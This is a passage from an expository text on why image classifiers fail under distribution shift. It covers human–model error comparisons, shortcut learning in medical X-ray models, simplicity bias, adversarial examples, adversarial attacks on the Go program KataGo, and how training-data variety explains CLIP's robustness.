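Each person's accuracy, a, is converted to ln(a / (1 − a)) before averaging. As with effective robustness, this scale spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On clear pictures, the average was about 2.14, equivalent to 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut accuracy to 70% would score about −4.6, and one that cut it to 50% would score about −7.6.

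A statistical clustering method then sorted the distortions into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call regimes:

- **Reference:** clear pictures and those with distortions that barely affect people.
- **Near-OOD:** people lose a moderate amount of accuracy.
- **Far-OOD:** people lose much more, but still do better than guessing.
- **Extreme-OOD:** people are guessing.

The researchers left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because people who are guessing make errors with no pattern that a model's errors could match.

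Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, analyse an image by building up from small neighbouring patches. Vision transformers can relate distant patches from the start. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with text. The researchers combined error consistency with a stricter measure, which is how often two observers who both get a picture wrong give the same wrong label. They then divided each model's result by the result for pairs of people.

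Vision-language models were consistently human-like in both the near and far groups. The paper contradicts itself on convolutional networks and transformers. According to its abstract, convolutional networks err more like people than transformers do on near-OOD pictures and less like people on far-OOD pictures, but its introduction reverses this. The results support the abstract. In the near group, convolutional networks and vision-language models both ranked significantly above transformers. In the far group, transformers and vision-language models both ranked significantly above convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise.

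These rankings don't show that a network's design makes the difference. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models trained on much larger collections of images paired with text. The group of nine "transformers" also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

No model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's. Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that people rely on similar features, while models rely partly on others. Moderate distortion makes some pictures ambiguous, and some of these suggest a particular wrong answer that several people then choose. As the distortion gets heavier, people's errors become more individual, so people also agree less with each other.

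The 31 models are older than today's leading systems. *DistortBench* (2026) tested people and newer vision-language models on a different skill, naming the distortion in a picture rather than the object. People recognised the over-smoothed look left by noise removal 83% of the time, while models averaged 26%. But people recognised over-saturated colours only 25% of the time, and this was not the weakest category for every model. The human figures come from three people and 256 images, with only a few images for some distortions, so the percentages for individual distortions are rough.

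### Are the comparisons fair?

A person who fails an eye test in a dark room may still have good eyesight. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) draws the same distinction for machines between performance, which is what a system does on a particular test, and competence, which is what it is capable of. People and machines may perform differently because of the test conditions, so researchers should put similar constraints on both before concluding that they work differently.

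Some comparisons have favoured people. Crowder and Malik (2022), in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, cut up small photographs and shuffled the pieces or pixels. They reported that people did far better than three networks on nearly every transformation. The only people tested were Crowder and Malik themselves. They had no time limit and chose from five answers, while the networks chose from 100 classes, so a guess would be right 20% of the time for a person and 1% for a network.

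The task can also differ. Early tests on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied scenes, found that models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) noticed that many ObjectNet pictures contain several objects, although the models had learned from pictures that mostly show one. When he gave the models only the part of the picture containing the object, accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 points. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. A substantial gap remained, so the clutter explained only part of the models' failure. Borji also found many pictures that people would struggle with.

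*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a more general bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics examine a machine's failures closely but measure them against an inflated idea of what people can do. Testing people on the same pictures is a good way to avoid this. In LAION-C, for example, the average person named fewer than a third of the objects under stickers.

Other conditions have held people back. Geirhos and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to keep people's brains from doing much more than the single pass the networks made over each image. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time. A driver who sees a shape in the fog, for example, can keep looking at it. But the students in LAION-C had 2.5 seconds and still did worse on average than the best model, so short exposure is unlikely to explain all of the models' success.

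People have a lifetime's experience of fog and blur, which is hard to control for, but they have probably never seen a photograph made of vertical line segments. Such distortions are a fairer test of how people and machines handle something new, though they are less like what a deployed system will encounter.

### Adversarial images affect people too

Several experiments have found that the changes in adversarial examples also influence people, though much less than they do machines.

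In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built images to fool many networks at once and showed them to people for about 60 to 70 milliseconds. People became more likely to choose the wrong class that the attack targeted. The effect might disappear if people had more time to look.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was subtle, and people had to choose one of the two, so they could pick a picture of a vase as more cat-like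 without thinking it showed a cat. A classifier attacked in this way can label the vase a cat with high confidence.

People can also guess how a machine will go wrong. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people adversarial images and asked them to pick the label a machine had given each one. People did better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed the data and disputed how much this result reveals about human vision, but its reviewers pointed out that the agreement was still significantly above chance. Picking the machine's answer from a short list is also different from mistaking the image for that object oneself.

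These experiments make it unlikely that adversarial changes are meaningless to people, but the changes affect classifiers much more strongly. A change too weak to alter a person's answer can still completely change a classifier's.

### When different errors are useful

Machines have closed the accuracy gap with people in recognizing objects under many distortions, but they still make different errors. Whether this difference is a drawback depends on how people use the system. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors are easier to predict and accept. A supervisor who knows which pictures are hard for people can guess when a model that makes human-like errors needs help.

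A model that makes mistakes on different pictures than people do is more useful as a second opinion. Two observers who work separately and are each right on 80 of 100 pictures would both miss about nine pictures if their error consistency were 0.331, the figure for two people in the 2020 test. They would both miss about five if it were 0.068, the figure for a person and ResNet-50. A person checking the network's answers would therefore have the right answer for about 15 of its 20 mistakes, compared with about 11 of another person's 20. This advantage disappears if nobody checks the network's answers against the pictures.

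## Why do trained systems rely on cues that stop working?

Training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the right answer in the training examples, even one that has little to do with the task. A model that relies on such a shortcut fails when the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. It could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures showed which of these the researchers wanted it to use.

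### Two cues, one of them fragile

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and both are equally common. In this invented example, the background points to the right answer in 95% of the training pictures, and the bird's shape does in 90%, because some birds are blurred or half hidden. The two cues are independent for each kind of bird, so a misleading background doesn't change the chance that the shape is misleading too.

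The best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right:

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

When the cues agree, their weights add up to 5.14, which corresponds to 99.4% confidence. When they disagree, the background's weight is larger by about 0.75, which corresponds to 68% confidence. The best classifier therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree, so it gives the same answers as one that ignores shape.

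| Background | Shape | Share of pictures in training | Share if the background cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The classifier is right in the first two rows, so it scores 95% in training and 5% after the reversal. A classifier that used only shape would score 90% both times. If the background became useless instead of reversing, and predicted the right label half the time, the first classifier would score 50%.

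Following the background is the best policy for the training data, so better optimisation wouldn't stop a classifier from doing it. A developer who compared the two classifiers on an ordinary test set would reject the one that used shape. Different training data would help. If a share q of the training pictures came from places where the background cue is reversed, the background would be right in 0.95 − 0.9q of them. Once q passed about 5.6%, this would fall below the 90% that shape achieves, and the best classifier would follow shape.

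### Hospitals as a cue

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran much the same experiment on real chest X-rays. They trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on images from both sources and from Indiana. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against about 1% at the other two. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the scale used earlier for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

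A network trained on data from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled patients, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Much of its apparent skill on the pooled patients came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The researchers then picked patients so that the hospital was either a strong cue or no cue, while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When Mount Sinai and NIH had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on their patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on their patients and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the two hospitals is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

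Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

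The early research models for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger cue. Their developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the answer perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models this way and found that the models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the left/right markers on an infected patient's X-ray with those on an uninfected patient's shifted the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

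DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because the two sets of labels meant different things. They relabelled the images from the other hospitals so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained. They also found that some irrelevant cues, such as how the patient was positioned, carried over from one collection to the other. A model that relies on such a cue can pass the usually recommended test at another hospital and still fail at a third.

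### Simple cues come first

In the bird example, the classifier relied on the background because it was the more accurate cue. Networks also tend to use the simpler of two equally accurate cues, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which every cue predicted the answer perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simplest cue. In one test with 249 complex cues and one simple one, scrambling all the complex cues did not affect the network's accuracy, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

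This preference is a problem because a network that used all 250 cues could lose one and still get the answer right. But the data were built to make the effect visible, and most real cues are neither perfect nor easy to rank by simplicity. Theorists have since proved versions of the result for small networks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined a feature and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that early in training, such a network's features cluster around a few directions, however large its hidden layer is. They also showed that the bias strengthens later in training for one type of data, and they suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions.

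Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should give up a simple cue. They treat learning as an attempt to record the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = L + N × c

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label given the rule's prediction. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate rule has a small c.

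Suppose this time that shape predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and background 90%. Recording each label then takes about 0.29 bits with the shape rule and 0.47 bits with the background rule. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a smaller total for rule and labels together only after about 5,500 examples. With fewer examples, the background rule gives the smaller total, although it is less accurate.

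More data can therefore remove a shortcut, but it can also introduce one. With enough examples, networks can benefit from learning complicated cues that hold only where the data came from. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Colour was a simple, unreliable cue, and a set of tiny watermarks was a complicated one. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts. The images were partly artificial, so the test doesn't show how large a real collection of photographs would have to be before adding more did harm.

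### Equal test scores, different models

Sometimes the training data don't favour any one rule. If background and shape had both predicted the correct label in every bird picture, a classifier could have relied on either, or on any mixture, and scored the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently under new conditions.

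Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs didn't predict its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet's photographs, two copies gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

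The same thing happened with ten models for detecting eye disease. They did about equally well on images from the types of camera used in training, but their results varied more on images from a new type. A hospital that tested them only on the original types would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which using the wrong cue improves accuracy on the training data, as in the bird example. In another such case, a skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any accurate model would have used them, whatever its seed.

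Random seeds explain only a small part of ResNet-50's loss on pixelated pictures. Copies trained with different seeds all lost roughly 56 points and differed from one another by only a few. Most of the loss must therefore come from something the copies shared, such as the training data or the preference for simple cues. Training several copies and keeping the best would have gained a few points at most.

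### Texture or small-scale shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) makes the most famous claim about which cues networks use. The researchers made the 1,280 pictures, mentioned earlier, that combine one object's shape with another's texture. For example, people called a cat with elephant skin a cat, while ResNet-50 called it an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

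Later researchers found problems with these pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from only the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as special training did.

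Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed such pictures to 88 people. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.73 about the shapes but only 0.29 about the textures. The usual score can also mislead, because it is a ratio. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

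Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away fine texture but kept the edges, ResNet-50 retained 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it retained 28%, while people retained 76%. Shuffling leaves the texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have retained more of its accuracy. They conclude that these networks depend on small-scale shape, such as the outline of an ear. The shuffled pictures also contain artificial edges between the pieces, which may themselves have lowered the network's accuracy.

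People were much less affected in both experiments, so people and older networks do differ, even if "texture bias" is the wrong name for the difference. The difference has narrowed, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe retained 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

### Newer models

Newer models still learn unreliable cues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks favoured texture on a small set of pictures with conflicting cues, while those trained with language guidance shifted towards shape. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which looks for unexpected associations in models that combine vision and language, calls finding them an unsolved problem because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Someone who suspects that a model uses backgrounds can test for it, but it might not occur to anyone to test for the colour scheme of a hospital's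 scanner.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how such a failure can arise in a small language model of the same general design as ChatGPT. Bhatia trained the model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Each solution started from a randomly scrambled board and came from the same step-by-step method. The model made exactly the same moves as that method on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards and failed to solve only two. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

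Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Training therefore barely penalized the model for failing on these easy boards, whatever rule it learned. A person who could solve the hard boards would find the easy ones trivial. The model is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often leading models fail this way.

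### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the extreme case, because an attacker searches for whatever a model is most sensitive to and changes it as little as possible to cause an error. Researchers disagree about why such small changes can fool a model.

One explanation is that these cues are shortcuts too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered photographs slightly so that a classifier mislabelled them. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these pictures, treating the wrong labels as correct. It recognised ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well above chance, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs. The experiment shows that some adversarial changes involve such patterns,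 though others may not.

An older explanation requires only a large number of inputs, not meaningful patterns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight, positive or negative but always of the same size, and adds up the results. If random noise raises or lowers every number by one step, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) the effect of changing one number. An attacker can instead raise the numbers with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. All the effects then add up, and the total changes by 150,528 times the effect of changing one number. This makes the attack about 388 times as strong as random noise that changes each number just as much. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes they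 often behave much like one.

The two explanations are compatible. The arithmetic shows why many tiny changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't predict that a classifier trained on wrongly labelled dogs will recognise real cats. The dispute matters because it affects whether making a model robust must reduce its ordinary accuracy. It will if the faint patterns are useful, because a robust model would have to ignore them. If they are accidents of the model's design, better training could in principle remove them without that loss.

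### A weak player beats a superhuman one

Go offers a cleaner test, because training a program to win should remove weaknesses that lose games. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. Search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

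The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but couldn't examine its internal numbers. The first version beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A simple rule about when to pass stopped that completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as it took to train KataGo.

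The second attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

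The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. The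 table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Practice with rings (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice with rings (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
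| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. All of these attacks used rings, but the ring's size and the stones inside it varied. Tseng and colleagues say people find the variants about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo had to learn them separately. They also found an unrelated attack that won 91% of games at 512 visits, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

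The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Fixed attacks were also easy to defend against, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough of them might eventually work.

The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Two copies of the same program rarely build these rings, so training barely penalizes the program for misjudging them, much as easy boards had little effect on the puzzle model's training. If so, KataGo was superhuman in the positions that normally arose in its games, but that strength didn't carry over to the rings.

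The attacker also had the advantage of playing as many games as it needed against an opponent that never learned from its losses. Nobody has run the same search against a human champion who couldn't learn between games, so these results don't rule out a comparable weakness in people. But a person who lost several large groups to the same trick would start watching for it.

### People use shortcuts too

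People and animals also rely on convenient cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these were using the smell of the paint instead. Students can do well on a multiple-choice exam by memorising a chapter they don't understand. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they lose much less accuracy than networks do when those surroundings are missing.

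Shortcuts alone therefore can't explain why machines are more brittle than people. People must either choose cues that hold up better or abandon bad ones sooner, and the experiments offer some support for both. In the experiment that included the cat with elephant skin, people were told that there was no right answer, and they still chose shape almost every time. Their years of experience with real cats probably helped. Most of the networks in these studies could not abandon bad cues after failing a test, because their training had ended. KataGo's developers had to notice the problem, build new practice positions and train the program again.

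Some failures don't involve a misleading cue. The Waymo on the flooded road, for example, had detected the water. Shortcuts better explain the failures of the X-ray models, because when researchers changed the suspected cue, the prediction changed too.

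## How much robustness comes from broader training data?

If a model relies on a shortcut because its training data contain no cases where the shortcut fails, developers can try collecting broader data. The idea is that brittleness is mostly a lack of coverage, so a system does well on the kinds of input in its training data and badly on the rest. Experiments on image models support much of this view. They also show that variety matters more than quantity, and that most things are too rare on the web for a model to learn them well.

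### When does low error carry over?

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on a classifier's error under new conditions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it in this form for classifiers that choose between two labels:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

D measures the distance between the old inputs and the new ones. Two classifiers of the kind in use may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and D is the largest difference in disagreement rate for any such pair. Developers can estimate D without knowing the right answers for any of the inputs.

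λ belongs to the single classifier that does best on both sets of data, and is the sum of its two error rates. It is large when the old and new data require different rules, as they would if every cat became a "dog". Estimating λ takes labelled examples from the new conditions, which developers often don't have.

To prove this, let h\* be the best joint classifier and h the classifier in use. On the new data, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is wrong. h\* and h disagree at most D more often on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So the error of h on the new data is at most its error on the old data, plus D, plus λ, which is the sum of h\*'s errors on the old and new data.

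The invented bird example shows what the limit can and can't do. Suppose the only available classifiers are one that follows the background and one that follows the bird's shape. They disagree on 14% of the training pictures and on 86% of the pictures after the background cue reverses, so D is 86 − 14 = 72 points. The shape classifier is wrong on 10% of each set, so λ is 10 + 10 = 20 points.

| | Background rule | Shape rule |
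|---|---|---|
| Error in training | 5% | 10% |
| D | 72 points | 72 points |
| λ | 20 points | 20 points |
| Upper limit on error after the reversal | 97% | 102% |
| Actual error after the reversal | 95% | 10% |

The limit is almost exact for the background rule but useless for the shape rule, which does well anyway. So when D is large, a classifier may still do well, but the limit doesn't guarantee it. Broader training data make D smaller. If half the training pictures came from places where the background cue is reversed, D would fall from 72 points to 36.

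No theorem can guarantee accuracy on inputs that the training data don't cover at all, and Zhao gives a simple proof. Suppose 30% of new inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training. Imagine two worlds where the right answers are opposite for this kind and the same for everything else. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any learning method produces the same classifier in both. Each of its answers on the new kind is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its overall error is 15% or more in at least one of them.

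This argument applies to people too. Anyone who copes with a new kind of input must be assuming that it resembles something familiar in the ways that matter. The same goes for a network, since the exact pixels of almost every photograph are new to it. If the network represents a dog in fog much as it represents a dog in sunshine, fog only slightly changes the input to the part of the network that chooses the label.

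Some training methods aim for this directly by penalising a network when a second network can predict, from the first network's internal description of an image, which source the image came from. Zhao points out that this can backfire because the source may carry information about the right answer. Removing that information can reduce D while raising λ.

### New photographs from the old source

Even a small, unintended difference between two sets of photographs can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage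 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. Taori and colleagues cite experiments in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance is too small, because with 10,000 photographs it would normally move a score by no more than about one point. Another suspect was the old test set itself, which researchers had used for years to choose between designs, so that their models might have become tuned to its particular photographs. In that case, the newest models should have gained little on the new photographs. They gained more:

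new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs came with 1.11 points on the new ones, so tuning to the old photographs is an unlikely cause of the drop in scores. The remaining explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder for models, although the researchers had tried to match the old ones. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new test set, the models scored almost exactly as well as they had on the old one.

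The formula also implies that ordinary progress narrows the gap only slightly. A model would need about 93% on the old photographs to score 83% on the new ones. A perfect score on the old photographs would correspond to only 91% on the new ones, though the straight line may not hold that far.

### Better models move along the line

Effective robustness is measured against fitted lines of this kind, which appear well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data for satellite images and wildlife photographs. Changing a model's design, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line rather than off it.

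The satellite and wildlife images came from WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as a change of hospital or camera location. The correlation was weaker on another WILDS dataset, of tissue samples, so a good score on familiar samples is a less reliable guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. If robustness depends on coverage, training on web photographs should help less with tissue samples than with everyday objects, because few of those photographs show tissue. According to Zhao, studies such as WILDS also show that data coverage and careful model selection can matter as much as the choice of a training method designed for robustness.

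The line can slope downward, meaning that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can cause this. Shortcuts can also cause it, as the background rule in the bird example shows.

Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues compared, more varied training data was the only thing that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One model trained on 11,000 kinds of object instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million extra images, was 1.1 points above the line, but another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below. In the bird example too, more pictures would help only if enough of them came from places where the background cue is reversed.

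### What made CLIP more robust?

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million web images to match each image with its own caption rather than another image's. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that such models closed up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven naturally shifted datasets. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 points, compared with 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

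CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five of these differences: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the phrases used at test time and the objective of matching images to captions.

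"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness. It recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then compared a model trained on the photographs and their text with one trained on the same photographs and ordinary class labels. At a given accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, the two models were about equally accurate on test sets with different kinds of images, and well below CLIP. Starting training from CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on those other test sets beyond what standard accuracy predicts.

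They also tested whether a model could become robust without CLIP-style training, using 15 million Flickr images on which that training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, by having it match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then taught it to classify using the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a model trained on all the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the caption-trained model. The labels still came from the text, but the researchers only searched it for class names.

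The phrases and the matching objective mattered little. In more than a hundred trials with different phrases, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if the model had mixed in random guesses. Networks trained by several pair-matching methods on ImageNet photographs alone showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as a cause without running a new experiment, because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

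The remaining explanation was the variety of the images. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use a huge range of pictures without paying people to label them.

Most of the models in these experiments were right on fewer than 40% of ImageNet photographs, so the result might not hold for more accurate models. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* by using an easier task with 100 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images from four sources was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million. This supports the conclusion that the quantity of data isn't the cause. But Feuer and colleagues also found that a model's design, size and image resolution could matter substantially. They measured average accuracy on shifted data, which these factors can raise without lifting a model above the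 line.

CLIP's advantage also depends on what counts as ordinary data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites research that used the 15 million Flickr images as a second reference alongside ImageNet and found no model significantly more robust than the others. The same paper found that further training on ImageNet made CLIP models less robust, though they kept part of their advantage. Both results fit the coverage view, since more kinds of picture are familiar to a model trained on varied images.

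### Had CLIP already seen the test?

A model trained on the web may do well on sketches because it has learned to generalise, or because its training data included many sketches. CLIP's training data are undisclosed, so researchers use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, as a stand-in. It contained near copies of about 3% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings.

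For each test drawing, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that picture was. This left out 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to score about 14%.

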